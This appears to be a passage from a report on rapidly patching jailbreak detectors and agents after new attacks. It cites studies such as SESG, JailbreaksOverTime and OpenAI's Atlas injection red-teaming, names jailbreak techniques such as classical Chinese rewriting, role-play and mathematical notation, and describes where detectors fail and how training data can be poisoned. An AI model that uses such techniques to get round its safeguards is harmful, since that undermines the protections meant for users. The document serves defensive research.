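Fine-tuning also benefited most from the mutants. With one observed example per strategy, the attack success rate over both test sets was 12% without mutants and about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. When there were fewer mutants, the researchers repeated data to keep the training set the same size, so the gain didn't come simply from more training. Mutants roughly halved the attack success rate for text patterns and the embedding classifier, but hardly lowered it for the added reminder.

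The evidence on false positives is weaker. Peng and colleagues reset the fine-tuned detector's threshold to keep its refusal rate the same as before, and refusals of ordinary chat messages rose only slightly. But the harmless training texts were also ordinary chat messages, with none written in the form of the attacks. The detector could therefore have learned to flag every cipher, harmless ones included, without doing worse on this test. The unseen variants were also fixed in advance, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the retrained detector.

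### Later tests of the method

Anthropic adopted Rapid Response for Claude Opus 4. The company aims to reinforce its detectors "within days to weeks" of discovering a jailbreak, depending on the threat, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It looks for new attacks by analysing past conversations, paying outsiders for reports and having vendors watch public forums and black markets. The document does not report how long any patch took.

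*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels raised detection from 95.8% to 99.7%, with 0.1% false positives. In the last month of data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining.

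This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Most of the data came from 76 public jailbreak prompts, which Piet and colleagues sampled according to popularity. When they tried two families of automated attack that were absent from the data, the retrained detector caught 10% and 14% of the successful attacks. A detector can't learn from attacks it wrongly labels as harmless. A separate monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks by testing whether a suspected jailbreak also worked with other harmful requests.

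*AdaptiveGuard* tries to find new attacks by looking for prompts that differ greatly from the detector's training data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, report that their small detector needed a median of two update steps to reach its best performance on a new attack. They also checked whether it forgot older material. Its F1 score on earlier data stayed near 85%, varying by only 0.4 points. The F1 score combines both kinds of error:

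$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FP$ the number of harmless texts flagged and $FN$ the number of attacks missed.

The most realistic test so far comes from Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that has updated the company's detector since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. For a new jailbreak technique, LLMs turn the examples into rewriting rules and apply them to harmful and harmless requests, producing about 4,000 training texts.

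The table gives F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for six threats in the order SESG dealt with them. Three are new jailbreak techniques and three are new kinds of harmful content.

| New threat | Before any update | Just before its own update | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
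| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play framing | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on earlier threats helped a little with later ones, but most of the improvement came when SESG trained on the threat itself. Five updates on earlier threats raised the score for mathematical notation by 10.7 points, and the update on mathematical notation added 28.3. The detector also scored between 92 and 98 on published attacks that used the same three techniques but that Sangfor had not used for training. So the updates carried over to other attacks of the same kind, much as Peng and colleagues had found.

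Like HASTE in its mixed settings, SESG uses more than the detector's mistakes. It keeps every text that the current detector gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, and adds some easy ones. In tests on two threats, leaving out the easy texts lowered the F1 score by 8 to 9 points.

An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. SESG dealt with 14 of 15 threats in about two months. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, because the LLMs that wrote its training texts were weak in that language.

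Noticing the threat is still the harder part to automate. When Ming and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on the same six threats, it never detected the two kinds of misinformation, because the texts looked ordinary. SESG relies partly on customers and staff to report threats. It also groups unusual conversations, but alerts staff only when a group reaches 30 conversations.

Staff have to confirm every threat before training begins. This takes time, but developers need to vet new examples because attackers can supply ones that corrupt the retrained detector, as *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows.

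### OpenAI's update cycle for Atlas

OpenAI tries to find attacks on its Atlas browser agent before outsiders use them. Its automated attacker tests injections in a simulator and revises them, much as GPT-Red does. The simulator returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which gives the attacker an advantage over outsiders because OpenAI doesn't show them the agent's full reasoning.

When the attacker finds a new class of injection that works, OpenAI trains the agent on it, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed. The attack records also help identify where other safeguards need work, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. The December 2025 update combined a retrained agent with stronger safeguards. OpenAI can also imitate attacks seen in real use and add them to the same cycle.

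The announcement describes this process but contains few results. It shows one successful attack, the resignation email, and reports that some attacks took the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. It doesn't give attack success rates before and after the update, how the update affected performance on benign tasks, or how long it took to go from discovery to release. Because OpenAI changed the agent and its safeguards together, even a single before-and-after comparison couldn't separate their effects. OpenAI published attack success rates only with later work such as GPT-Red.

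### Checks before release

A test on new mutants of the observed attack shows whether the patch fixes the immediate problem. To see whether the patch also helps against other attacks, the developer needs attack families that have never been in training. These are hard to keep in reserve, because once the developer trains on one in response to a failure, they can no longer use it to measure transfer and have to find another.

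Harmless text needs the same mutations as the attacks. Sangfor's original detector caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but also flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. Nearly all the improvement was on harmless prompts, so a test containing only attacks would not have shown it. For a new jailbreak technique, SESG also requires 20–30% of the harmless training texts to closely resemble attacks.

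The release rule should limit false positives directly. SESG releases an update if its F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, a detector that caught 99% of attacks and flagged 9% of harmless texts would have an F1 score of 95.2, enough to pass. A 2026 talk abstract published by SecWest, a security conference organiser, describes a stricter rule, under which a new detector ships only if detection holds up and false positives stay within a set limit.

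Checking such a budget requires a large test. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.5%, the developer needs about 600 harmless texts with no false positives. For an agent, the budget limits how much benign utility it may lose. A set of 97 tasks, like the one He and colleagues used, is too small to reliably detect a loss of one or two points.

Public pressure can push developers towards broad blocking. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that Anthropic made the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 cautious, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that many users had complained about this.

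Finally, the developer should rerun old attacks after every update. SESG reduces forgetting by training each new version from the same base model on data kept from all rounds. However, its release rule compares each version only with the previous one, so a detector could lose 4 points on an old threat in each of five updates, 20 points in total, and still pass every time. In practice, the score on each of the six threats stayed within 1.5 points of its level after the update for that threat. Comparing each version with the best earlier score would catch a gradual decline.

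### What a patch is worth

The value of a patch depends on how long attackers can use the new attack before the release and how soon they find another one afterwards. Suppose they make the same number of attempts every day. The developer takes $D$ days to detect the attack and $R$ days to retrain, test and release. The patch then removes a share $e$ of the successes for $S$ days, until attackers have a new strategy and the cycle starts again. Compared with never patching, the share of successes prevented is

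$$V = e\,\frac{S}{D+R+S}.$$

The table assumes that $e$ is 90%, slightly less than the 93.6% average reduction that Peng and colleagues measured on unseen variants.

| Days to detect | Days to retrain and release | Days until a new strategy | Successes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 30 | 68% |
| 7 | 1 | 30 | 71% |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 79% |
| 7 | 3 | 5 | 30% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 64% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 10% |

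Three days is within the range for Sangfor's manual process, and one day is the upper end for SESG. If detection takes a week, retraining in one day instead of three prevents only about 4% more of the successes. Detecting the attack in one day instead of seven prevents 12% more, even if retraining takes three days. Even a perfect patch in the first row would prevent only 75%, less than the imperfect patch with faster detection.

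How quickly attackers change strategy matters even more. The jailbreaks in the 2023 data changed slowly enough for monthly retraining to keep up, but skilled attackers can be much faster. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. If attackers could repeat that after every patch, the developer would be in the last row of the table. Most attackers have less skill and worse access, so this is close to a worst case.

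Training on mutants can make the patch more effective against variants. It can also lengthen $S$ if attackers have to find a new strategy instead of rewording the old one.

A fix can take longer to release than the retraining time suggests. On June 12, 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after researchers reported a jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline. According to Tom's Hardware, the fix that ended the 18-day standoff was a single filter tuned to one technique, and a government centre reviewed it before the restrictions ended. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This figure does not cover variants of the attack. Taking the model offline kept attackers from using the jailbreak in the meantime, but it also prevented all ordinary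 use.

Unless a developer finds and patches an attack before anyone else discovers it, as OpenAI hopes to do with Atlas, some attempts will succeed before the patch. The calculation counts all of these as equally harmful, which is reasonable for spam or minor fraud. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer can cause substantial harm.
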